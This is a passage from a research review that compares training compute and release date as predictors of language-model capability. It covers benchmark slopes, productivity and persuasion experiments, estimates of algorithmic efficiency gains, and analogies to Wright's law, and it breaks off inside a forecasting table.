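Some flattening remained after the adjustment. A curve with a falling slope fitted slightly better than the straight line, with an R² of 0.972. The researchers call the evidence for diminishing returns to compute weak, and two families are too few to settle the question.

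*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides a rough check, because it relates its capability scale to METR's time horizons:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Doubling compute lengthens the horizon by 36% with the Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12, and by 54% with the average slope of 0.168. The check is only partly independent because both studies include Llama 3.1 and rely on benchmark scores.

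### Professional work

Two randomised experiments have tested whether models with better test scores make people more productive. In the first, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translator received one of 13 language models or no AI help, and could earn a bonus for high-quality work. Access to a model cut the average time per task from about ten minutes to seven.

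For translators using a model, a tenfold increase in its training compute reduced the time they took by 12.3%, or about 3.7% per doubling. Professional graders also rated their work 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase, or 0.08 points per doubling. Faster work and extra bonuses together raised the translators' earnings per minute by 16.1% for each tenfold increase, or 4.8% per doubling.

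Translators who had been slow on a first task without AI saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase in training compute, compared with 4.9% for faster translators. Per doubling, the savings were 6.4% and 1.5%. The average gain therefore depends on who takes part in the experiment, as well as on the models.

In the second experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as writing reports, analysing test results and making slides. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. A tenfold increase in compute reduced the time by about 6%, or 1.8% per doubling, but the estimate is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31). The 95% interval per doubling runs from about 5% less time to about 2% more.

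Translation may suit language models better. Merali cites research that ranks translation among the occupations most exposed to AI. But the interval in the second experiment is so wide that the true effects could also be the same.

Merali also measured quality by having 11 models do the written and analytical tasks on their own. Experts graded the models' answers as they graded the participants' work. On a scale from 0 to 7, the models' grades rose by 0.51 points per tenfold increase in compute, or 0.15 per doubling. The best models averaged above 6, while people without AI averaged 3.5. When people worked with a model, however, the average grade was about 4.35 whether the model was small or large. Participants improved the drafts of weak models but made those of strong models worse.

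A grade of 5 doubled a participant's pay, so many people with the strongest models could have earned more by submitting the model's answer unchanged. They may not have recognised how good it was, or may have given the model poorer instructions than the researchers did. Either way, a model's own test scores can rise with each doubling of compute without the finished work improving. The experiment used a plain chat window with limited tools, and people who use AI every day may have learned to rely on it differently.

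Merali also estimates that each year of AI progress cut task time by 8%, and attributes 56% of this to compute. The 56% figure is unreliable because it compares estimates from different samples. The compute estimate includes only people who had a model, while the yearly estimate also includes people who had no AI, whom Merali entered as if they had a model from November 2022. Part of the yearly trend could therefore be the effect of having any AI at all.

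Neither experiment held the training recipe fixed, so the gains per doubling may include some of the benefit of better recipes.

### Political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) went further in separating compute from later training. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue. They rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these people's final ratings and those of a control group.

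The researchers post-trained some open models from the Llama and Qwen families themselves, using the same 100,000 example conversations each time. Among these models, persuasion rose by 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute, or 0.55 points per doubling (95% interval 0.43 to 0.68). Compute ranged from 7 × 10²¹ to almost 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 12 doublings. The pre-training recipes still differed between families. The researchers call their compute figures "effective", but the figures for the open models are ordinary training compute, calculated with the formula 6ND.

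Among models with the developers' own post-training, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the gain was only 0.1 points per doubling, with an interval of −0.4 to 0.6. Each company trains its models differently and the compute figures are estimates, so this doesn't show that compute stopped helping at the frontier. The average across all the models was 0.48 points per doubling.

Changes in post-training could easily outweigh a doubling of training compute. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version in a direct comparison, although the researchers list the same compute for both. At the average rate, that gain would take about seven doublings. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade someone most. Using it to choose Llama 3.1 8B's replies raised their effect from about 6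 points to 9, roughly the gain expected from five or six doublings. The training compute figure doesn't include the extra compute this method uses during the conversation.

### How well past gains predict the next one

A slope fitted to existing models may not hold for the next one. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) tested this on models that predate reasoning systems. Predictions for models with ten times as much compute as those used in the fit were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks. For individual BIG-Bench tasks, the average error was 18 points. At 0.24 in log-odds per doubling, a tenfold increase in compute adds at most about 20 points to a score, so an 18-point error is nearly as large as the biggest gain the slope predicts.

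In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published attempts to predict task scores from pre-training loss and found that the expected straight-line relation fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could alter the trend.

Owen's errors suggest that averages over many tasks are steadier than results on single tasks. Similarly, the combined capability score in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. This supports using a gain per doubling for general capability, but such a figure is less useful for predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

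### Comparing the estimates

The table converts the main results to one doubling of training compute. The ranges are 95% intervals unless marked otherwise.

| Measure and source | Sample | Models from | Held fixed | Gain per doubling | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, Mertens and colleagues | 809 models | 2022–2025 | Developer and period | 0.24 in log-odds | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| MMLU-Pro, large models, Mertens and colleagues | 61 models from major developers | 2022–2025 | Developer and period | 0.14 in log-odds | 0.07 to 0.21 |
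| Stitched capability scale, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3 families of 4 models | 2023–2024 | Recipe | 0.12 units (2.8 ECI points) | 0.08 to 0.14 across families |
| Time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues | 2 families, 30 data points | 2024 | Recipe, with balanced training | 37% longer | No interval given; flatter at the top |
| Translation time, Merali | 300 translators, 13 models | Up to 2024 | Neither recipe nor date | 3.7% less | p = 0.001 |
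| Time on business tasks, Merali | 316 tasks done with AI | 2022–2025 | Neither recipe nor date | 1.8% less | 5% less to 2% more |
| Grade of model working alone, Merali | 109 answers, 11 models | 2022–2025 | Neither recipe nor date | 0.15 points out of 7 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| Persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues | Open models with the same post-training | Up to 2024 | Post-training | 0.55 points out of 100 | 0.43 to 0.68 |

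The estimates for test scores agree fairly well. Meta's model families gain two to three ECI points per doubling of training compute, which would add 0.2 to 0.33 to the log-odds on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 per ECI point. The estimate from 809 models falls in that range. The two ways of estimating the time horizon agree about as well, with gains of 36 to 54% per doubling.

Several results also hint at smaller gains for larger models. The slope on MMLU-Pro is lower in the upper half of the compute range, the time horizon levels off, and Llama 3.1 has a lower slope than Meta's earlier families. Each result could have another explanation, such as wrong compute figures or unbalanced training. The three results are also not independent, because two of them involve Llama 3.1.

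An average of the table's rows would be meaningless because a change in log-odds and a percentage of working time have no common unit, and nobody has measured a relation that would convert one into the other. Even the two MMLU-Pro rows shouldn't be averaged, because someone planning a large training run needs the slope for large models. The estimates also come from different conditions. The family estimates apply to a developer who keeps the same recipe and buys more chips, while Merali's come from models that may differ in age and design. Merali's estimates also reflect the behaviour of the people using the models, which more training compute does not change.

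## Separating compute from better algorithms and data

Capability rises about twice as much per doubling of training compute across successive frontier models as it does within one model family, because developers improve their algorithms and data while they add compute. The slope of a line fitted to capability against compute across frontier models therefore includes some of the effect of better algorithms and data.

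To separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms and data, researchers need cases where they don't rise together. They have looked at models within the same family, models whose compute was unusually high or low for their time, and models of equal capability.

### Model families

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses lines fitted to Meta's model families, capability = k × ln C + b, where C is training compute and b rises with better algorithms and data. With the average k of 0.168, the researchers calculated b for the other models by subtracting k × ln C from each model's capability. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With the same algorithms and data, a developer would have to multiply compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, to raise capability by that much. The researchers therefore estimate that the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a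 year.

A small error in the slope k greatly changes the estimated yearly gain in efficiency, because k is the divisor inside an exponential. The LLaMA 2 slope of 0.20 gives a fourfold gain, while the LLaMA 3.1 slope of 0.12 gives a 20-fold gain. Adding the uncertainty in the trend of b widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold. The estimate also applies a slope from twelve models by one company to the whole field, and other developers' models may respond to compute differently.

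The estimate also depends on which models count as the frontier. Some models set capability records mainly because their developers spent so much on compute. Tracking the models with the highest b instead of those with record capabilities raised the central estimate to ninefold.

### Regression with release dates

A single regression can estimate the separate effects of compute and time. In the Rosetta Stone data, this gives a 20-fold yearly gain in efficiency, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40. Compute and date are so closely correlated that the result depends on the few models that depart from the trend, and those models may be unusual in other ways.

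The best-known estimate comes from a more elaborate regression on hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed for a given performance in pre-training halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain a year. Their formula assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date, which Anson Ho calls "clearly false" in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI.

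Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows how a link between the quality of developers' training recipes and the amount of data they use can bias the result. The method divides the yearly improvement by β, the exponent for the return to more training data. If developers with weaker recipes compensate by using more data, data looks less useful than it is, so the estimate of β is too low and the method overstates progress. If the developers with the best recipes also use the most data, the method understates progress.

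The regression puts β at around 0.04. Experiments that keep the algorithms fixed avoid mixing the effects of recipe quality and data, and the corrected Chinchilla fit gives 0.37, about nine times as much. Whitfill's first rough estimate is that the method overstates the rate of progress by a factor of nine. Because the rate is logarithmic, the full correction would reduce a threefold yearly gain to a 13% gain. The size of the error depends on how strongly recipe quality and data are related, which nobody has measured directly. Ho concedes that the objection could be devastating for his paper.

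### The least compute for a given capability

An analyst can choose a level of capability and measure how fast the least compute used to reach it falls, which avoids having to estimate the return to compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this for ten narrow bands of capability. The estimated reductions in compute range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of 10-fold. Moving a band from 1.3–1.6 to 1.4–1.7 on the capability scale changes the estimate from 300-fold to 10-fold a year.

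Estimates for image models have the same weakness. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. Those rates equal yearly gains of about 3-fold and 250,000-fold.

The first model to reach a given level of capability may have used far more compute than necessary, and one that used less may follow within weeks. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and used a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

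The method also counts distillation as progress. According to Epoch AI's essay, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. This saves compute for anyone who wants BERT's capabilities, but it requires BERT to exist already, and it doesn't show that a developer could have used distillation to surpass BERT.

### Splitting the gain at the frontier

The estimates from model families allow a simple split of the yearly gain. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, the two contributions are

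compute: 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 capability units a year

better recipes: 0.30 units a year

They add up to 0.57 units, close to the observed 0.55 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Over 2.32 doublings, that is about 0.24 units per doubling along the frontier, compared with 0.12 at a fixed recipe. These rates are equivalent to 5.8 and 2.8 ECI points per doubling, near the 6 and 2.4 calculated earlier from newer editions of the index.

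The close match between 0.57 and 0.55 isn't evidence for the split, however. The researchers calculated b as whatever remains after subtracting the part due to compute, so for the same models the two parts must add up to the whole rise, whatever the value of k. Repeating the calculation with other estimates from the same study shows this:

| Source of the slope | k | From compute | From recipes | Total | Compute's share | Yearly efficiency gain |
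|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 49% | 5× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 55% | 4× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 33% | 20× |
| All models, ignoring dates | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 63% | 2.7× |
| Regression with dates | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 35% | 20× |

The total hardly changes, but compute's share ranges from a third to nearly two thirds. The 63% estimate is probably too high because that fit ignores dates. The data therefore support a figure of about 0.24 units per doubling along the frontier, provided compute did grow fivefold. They don't show how much of that gain compute alone would have produced.

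### How fast recipes improve

The highest of the main estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and uses the least-compute method with scores from the Artificial Analysis index. The median fall in the compute needed to reach a given score is 16-fold a year. An average with weights the author chose is about 60-fold, but one score level, where the compute requirement fell 30,000-fold a year, raises that average. Overall, the author expects a 20-fold fall each year.

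Catch-up means reaching a capability that an earlier model already reached. Developers who are catching up can learn from the earlier model's outputs, and they know the goal is achievable. The rate of catch-up helps predict how soon smaller developers will be able to train a model as capable as today's best, but it is a poor guide to how much improved algorithms and data contribute to new records.

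| Estimate | Method | Yearly efficiency gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Regression, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Model families | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Regression with dates | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Least compute | 10× | 2× to 400× |
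| MIRI | Least compute, catch-up | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× around a guess of 20× |
| Ho's essay for Epoch AI | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges around the MIRI author's guess and Ho's estimate are 80% intervals, but the range for the Rosetta Stone's least-compute method runs from its lowest result to its highest.

Ho's figure includes post-training, which the other estimates capture poorly because developers publish little about how much compute it uses. In a simpler comparison, he notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, which suggests a gain of two- to fivefold a year. He expects that training aimed at benchmarks inflates the estimates somewhat.

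If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows g-fold, compute's share of the frontier gain is ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln g). That share is 41% at Ho's best guess for g and ranges from 29% to 70% across his interval. If efficiency grew threefold a year, the share would be 59%.

Estimates that agree may still measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three published rates with halving times of six to eight months. One is a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Another, threefold a year, is for the cost of running models, and the article attributes most of it to distillation. The article argues that the three similar rates have different explanations, so their agreement is weak evidence for any of them.

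### Which improvements saved compute?

These statistical estimates don't show which changes to the recipe made it more efficient. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, experiments in which researchers replace one part of a model with an alternative, often an older one, and measure how much more compute the model then needs. They compared the compute that each version of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

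| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A newer optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67× |
| A newer way to encode word positions (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17× |
| A different learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05× |

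The compute savings from separate changes don't multiply. With four changes made since 2017 reversed at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, compared with the 3.55 times expected from reversing each one separately. Parts of an old design probably work well together, so putting just one of them into a new model does more harm than it would in the old design.

Moving from an LSTM to a modern Transformer cut the compute needed 7.9-fold at this scale. Published estimates for other improvements are about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better tokenisers. Multiplied together, these gains come to 76-fold. The regression by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

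### Savings that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues suspected that small experiments understate some improvements. To test this, they subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from each loss, then fitted power laws to the LSTM and Transformer runs described earlier.

| Model | Exponent | Fall in reducible loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 4.5% |
| Older-style Transformer | 0.089 | 6.0% |
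| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 6.2% |

These falls are smaller than the 10 to 12% in the Chinchilla fits, which used different text and a different tokeniser. Comparing the three designs is more informative because they all used the same text and tokeniser.

The difference in exponents determines how the saving changes with scale. Suppose an old recipe has reducible loss p × C^(−m) and a new one has q × C^(−n). Setting the two losses equal gives the compute that the old recipe would need to match a new model trained with compute C. Dividing that amount by C gives

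saving = constant × C^(n/m − 1)

If the exponents n and m are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. With exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, the saving grows as C^0.39, so each doubling of the Transformer's compute raises it by 31% and each tenfold increase raises it 2.4-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the saving was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017.

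They found a second growing saving, by calculation rather than experiment, in the switch from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, Kaplan's rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. Following the Chinchilla formula would match the Kaplan-style model's loss with 3.7 times less compute. That figure uses the originally published Chinchilla constants, and the corrected ones would reduce it to about 2.4. It also assumes that developers followed each rule in turn, but for many models outsiders don't know whether they did.

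At 2023 compute levels, their extrapolation gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from replacing LSTMs with Kaplan-style Transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from the new balance of parameters and data, and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else they counted. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two gains, which grow with compute, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

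### Compute or time?

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this result allows another interpretation of the historical data. Training compute has grown steadily, so if the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, measured efficiency will rise every year even if nobody invents a better algorithm. A regression that includes dates would attribute that rise to the passage of time.

They illustrate the point with an imagined series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with ever more compute. Compared with an LSTM, the models' efficiency rises by 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, it stays twice as high, so the rate of progress is zero. Only the reference recipe differs between the two comparisons.

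Past progress measured against an old recipe therefore does not guarantee future progress relative to current models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is more cautious, calling the same kind of findings weak evidence that inferences from past algorithmic progress are invalid.

Research still matters under this argument. Researchers had to invent the Transformer before extra compute could benefit from its steeper curve, and on these estimates it already saved a great deal of compute at 2017 budgets. The saving later grew because of both the new design and the extra compute, so crediting all of that growth to either one would be arbitrary. The experiments do cast doubt on the idea that progress comes from many small inventions at a steady pace, since most of the tested changes from after 2017 saved little.

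### How far the experiments reach

The largest Transformer in the scaling runs had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. The researchers used 40 tokens per parameter, so the usual formula gives roughly 1 to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for training these models. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP takes 16 or 17 doublings of compute, far more than the nearly seven doublings in the best extrapolation from particle physics described earlier. Nobody knows whether the gap between the exponents stays the same over that range.

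The researchers tested how much this matters by making the gap 25% narrower or wider. With the curves still matched to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving in 2023 ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or 1.8- to 2.6-fold a year over eleven years. In both cases, most of the saving still comes from improvements whose value grows with compute, so this conclusion is less sensitive to the size of the gap than the total is.

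Better tuning of the LSTM could shrink the gap. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture, tried LSTMs with one and two layers, and kept the better version. But they found little published work on scaling LSTMs, while the field has spent years learning to scale Transformers. They call this a key limitation and acknowledge that better settings could even change the scaling relationship. The error margins on the exponents, at most 0.001, don't include this uncertainty.

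They also ran no experiments on data quality, partly because losses on different texts aren't comparable. Their main total excludes gains from better datasets and tokenisers. A study they cite claims a tenfold saving for its own dataset, DCLM, but found that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Data could therefore account for much of the remaining 6.5-fold gap between their total and the 22,000-fold estimate.

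Other evidence suggests a larger role for data. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) covers model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText, from 2019, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on scrapes of the whole internet, and its creators trained a classifier to pick text likely to improve a model. Patel and Han found that data contributed more than model design, but they call it naive to conclude that most AI progress from 2019 to 2024 was just better data engineering. Their finding is consistent with the ablations, in which changes to the Transformer since 2017 saved little compute.

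Ho also thinks better data explains much of the progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model about a million times as efficient. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho doubts that architectural changes could account for a gain that large. He suggests two other explanations, carefully filtered and synthetic text and savings that grow with compute, but isn't sure that they are enough together. Better data more easily explains why capabilities rose over the year before his essay, because training compute didn't grow much in that time and an advantage that grows only with compute can't account for the rise.

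The experiments also leave out post-training. They only cover innovations up to 2023, before reasoning models, and they measure loss on ordinary text. A reasoning model can get much better at hard problems with little change in that loss. The evidence for compute as the main driver is therefore strongest for pre-training before 2023, and it doesn't show what has driven the gains since.

### When one multiplier is not enough

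Effective compute, the product of training compute and an efficiency multiplier, works as an index only if a better training recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If a recipe changes the slope of the scaling curve, the saving varies with scale and no single multiplier is right. The result also depends on the baseline. Using the extrapolated 3,360-fold saving over an LSTM, a mixture-of-experts Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would have 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, it would have 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, a difference of almost 11 doublings.

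The choice of reference recipe also changes the size of a doubling. With scaling exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, doubling a Transformer's actual compute adds 1.39 doublings of LSTM-equivalent compute. A chart of capability against effective compute could therefore show a different gain per doubling for each reference recipe, even with the same models and scores.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how wrong the usual calculation of algorithmic progress could be. It writes the standard assumption as capability = A × T, where T is training compute and A is the state of algorithms, so an analyst can find A by dividing capability by compute. It also considers an extreme alternative, capability = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. If algorithms were already ahead of compute, capability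 would equal T × T, and dividing it by compute would give T instead of A. The analyst would report that algorithms were improving exactly as fast as compute was growing, even if the algorithms had not changed.

The paper says that Gundlach and colleagues have shown "conclusively" that the standard formula is wrong, which is too strong a claim for current models given the size of the experiments. Among Transformers, the evidence that the slope changes is weak. The older and modern versions have nearly the same exponent, Meta's successive families show no steady rise in k, and the increase that Mertens and colleagues found between periods was smaller than its uncertainty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* recognises that efficiency might improve faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but had too little data to test this. A single multiplier may therefore be a fair approximation for comparing recent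 Transformers of similar size, but it fails for comparisons with LSTMs.

Reinforcement learning poses a harder problem, because recipes can differ in the highest pass rate they reach. If the old recipe levels off below a new model's score, no amount of compute would bring it to that score, so the multiplier has no finite value.

An index of progress should therefore use actual training compute as its axis and report efficiency separately, stating the reference recipe and the scale of the comparison. For the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, it should report how much less compute the Transformer needs at two or more levels of loss and label any frontier-scale estimate as an extrapolation.

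## Is compute a steadier index than the calendar?

Training compute is a better axis than the date only if capability follows it more steadily. "Steadier" could mean any of four things:

- The gain per doubling of compute stays the same from one period to the next, while the gain per year changes.
- A trend fitted to earlier models predicts later ones with a smaller error.
- Models with equal compute differ less in capability than models released at the same time.
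- The figures are available early enough to use.

An index can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, compute might explain why a large model beats a small one released on the same day, but still be a poor predictor of how well next year's best model will perform.

### Time and production in other technologies

Students of technology faced a similar choice long before language models. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that the cost of a product falls exponentially with time. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, holds that the cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If y is the cost of one unit, t is time and x is the number of units produced so far, the two laws are

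Moore: y = B × e^(−mt)

Wright: y = B × x^(−w)

where B, m and w are constants that differ between technologies.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these laws and four others on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, transistors and solar panels. Each technology had between 10 and 39 years of data. The researchers used hindcasting, which means they fitted each law to the data before a past date and predicted the costs after it.

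Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts than the other laws. The researchers measured forecast error as the logarithm of the ratio between actual and predicted cost, and modelled the square root of its absolute value. This square root started at 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the law, and grew by 0.024 to 0.028 with each year of the forecast. If the logarithms are in base 10 and the square root starts at 0.17, a typical ten-year forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.47 at the slowest growth rate and 1.59 at the fastest. Moore's law did slightly worse than Wright's at long range, and the difference was borderline statistically significant. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

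The economist Devendra Sahal had earlier proposed a simple explanation for the near tie. If cumulative production grows exponentially, as x = A × e^(gt), Moore's law turns into Wright's law with w = m/g. Cumulative production did grow roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 cases. Nagy and colleagues estimated w, m and g separately for each technology and found that w was close to m/g. The same algebra converts 14 ECI points a year into 6 points per doubling of compute.

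They also tried a law that includes both time and production. It fitted past costs well but made large and erratic errors when predicting later ones, so they dropped it from the comparison. The mixed rule in the first section, which adds 7 points for each year and 3 for each doubling of compute, could have the same problem. It may be closer to the truth than either simple trend, but we can't reliably estimate its two numbers from a short series in which time and compute rise together.

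The analogy with AI isn't exact, because Wright's x is an industry's total output to date, while training compute is measured for a single model. Under steady exponential growth, the latest model's compute and the total used so far grow at the same rate, so the difference matters only when growth speeds up or slows down.

### Why steady growth hides the difference

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out how much a forecaster can gain from using production instead of time. They assumed that Wright's law is true, apart from random shocks each year, and that the forecaster knows future production. The expected squared error of a forecast is then

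σ² × [τ + (τ²/m) × r_f² / (v + r_p²)]

Here σ² is the variance of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is now the number of yearly changes used to fit the law. The average yearly growth of log production is r_p in the past and r_f in the future, and v is the variance of its past growth. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated slope.

If production always grows at the same rate, v is zero, r_f equals r_p, and the error becomes σ² × (τ + τ²/m), which is the formula for a forecast by date. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, had already tested a version of the date formula on 53 technologies and found that it described the actual forecast errors well.

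Fluctuations in growth make the effect of production easier to estimate, but they have to be large to help much. Suppose training compute grows by an average of 2.32 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of one doubling (a figure invented for illustration). With five years of data and a forecast two years ahead, the typical error is only 2% smaller than it would be if compute grew at a constant rate. A forecast by date would do somewhat worse, because it treats every swing in compute as unexplained noise.

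Lafond and colleagues tested their method on 51 products and, like Nagy and colleagues, found that the two laws performed similarly. They concluded that forecasts by date are just as good, and more convenient, when past trends continue. Wright's law is useful for predicting what would happen if production changed, provided that production really causes the fall in cost. This may not hold, since a lower price can also raise demand and therefore production. Similarly, better AI models could attract the money that pays for larger training runs.

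The advantage of Wright's law in such tests also depends on production figures that a real forecaster would not have. To predict the cost in a given year, a forecaster must first predict production, and any error in that prediction carries over to the cost. A compute-based forecast of AI capability in a given year likewise requires predicting compute first.

### Predicting later open models from compute

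Zhang and colleagues ran the largest test of whether language models' scores keep the same relation to compute over time. They sorted models from a public leaderboard into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. For each of six benchmarks, they took the S-curve from each of the first three periods and checked whether 98% of the next period's models fell below it.

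The share stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98% on MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Too many newer models beat the curve from the earliest period on MATH Lvl 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. The average error across these six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute.

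Errors this small don't show that the S-curve predicts well, because a curve drawn at a score of 100% for every model would have a lower average error. All the models would be at or below that curve, so its error would be exactly 2 points on every benchmark. That would pass the 2-point test, yet the curve would predict nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the pinball loss, which depends on how far each model is from the curve. For a 98% curve, it penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below. The S-curve's loss on later models was 21% lower than the flat line's, which is better evidence that compute helps predict scores.

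The flat line is a weak baseline, however. It assigns the same attainable score to a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, and both kinds appear in every period, so any measure of size would improve on it. Zhang and colleagues did not compare compute with a trend over time, and periods that mostly lasted three months would have given them little opportunity to test one. They also restricted each test to the range of compute that both periods covered, so the results don't show how well the curve predicts larger models.

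Many of the "later" models were also new versions of old ones. Developers built 167 of the models in the first period and 197 of the models in the last period on Llama 3 8B. These models share the same pre-training recipe and compute and differ only in their later training, so a stable curve is less surprising.

As a further check over a longer period, the researchers evaluated about 2,400 more open-weight models released between April 2024 and March 2026, including new families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The best of these generally stayed below the curves fitted to the leaderboard, with the main exceptions again on MATH Lvl 5.

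Over several years, the relation looks less stable. In a separate analysis of model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated how much a doubling of parameters raises the attainable score at the beginning and end of their data:

| Benchmark | Gain in log-odds per doubling of parameters, earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Lvl 5 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model also rose on both tests. Some of that rise comes from extra compute, because developers now train models of a given size on more text. The earliest scores were also close to the floor, where size can make little visible difference. Even so, these estimates don't support a constant slope from 2022 to 2026. The stability Zhang and colleagues found applies to open models over months, on most but not all subjects.

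### Date against compute

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, directly compared training compute and release date as predictors. They divided 38 models with scores on the same six benchmarks into four groups of about equal size by release date. They fitted each method to the earliest group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on.

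They counted only pre-training compute and, like Whitfill and colleagues, used the Chinchilla formula to adjust it for imbalance between parameters and text.

Some of their methods predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or date. Others first predicted a general measure of capability and then converted it into a score. One such measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The other, called PC-1, summarises a model's scores on several benchmarks in a single number. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses, in percentage points:

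| Models tested | Method | Error using compute | Error using date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Direct | 10.2 | 14.6 |
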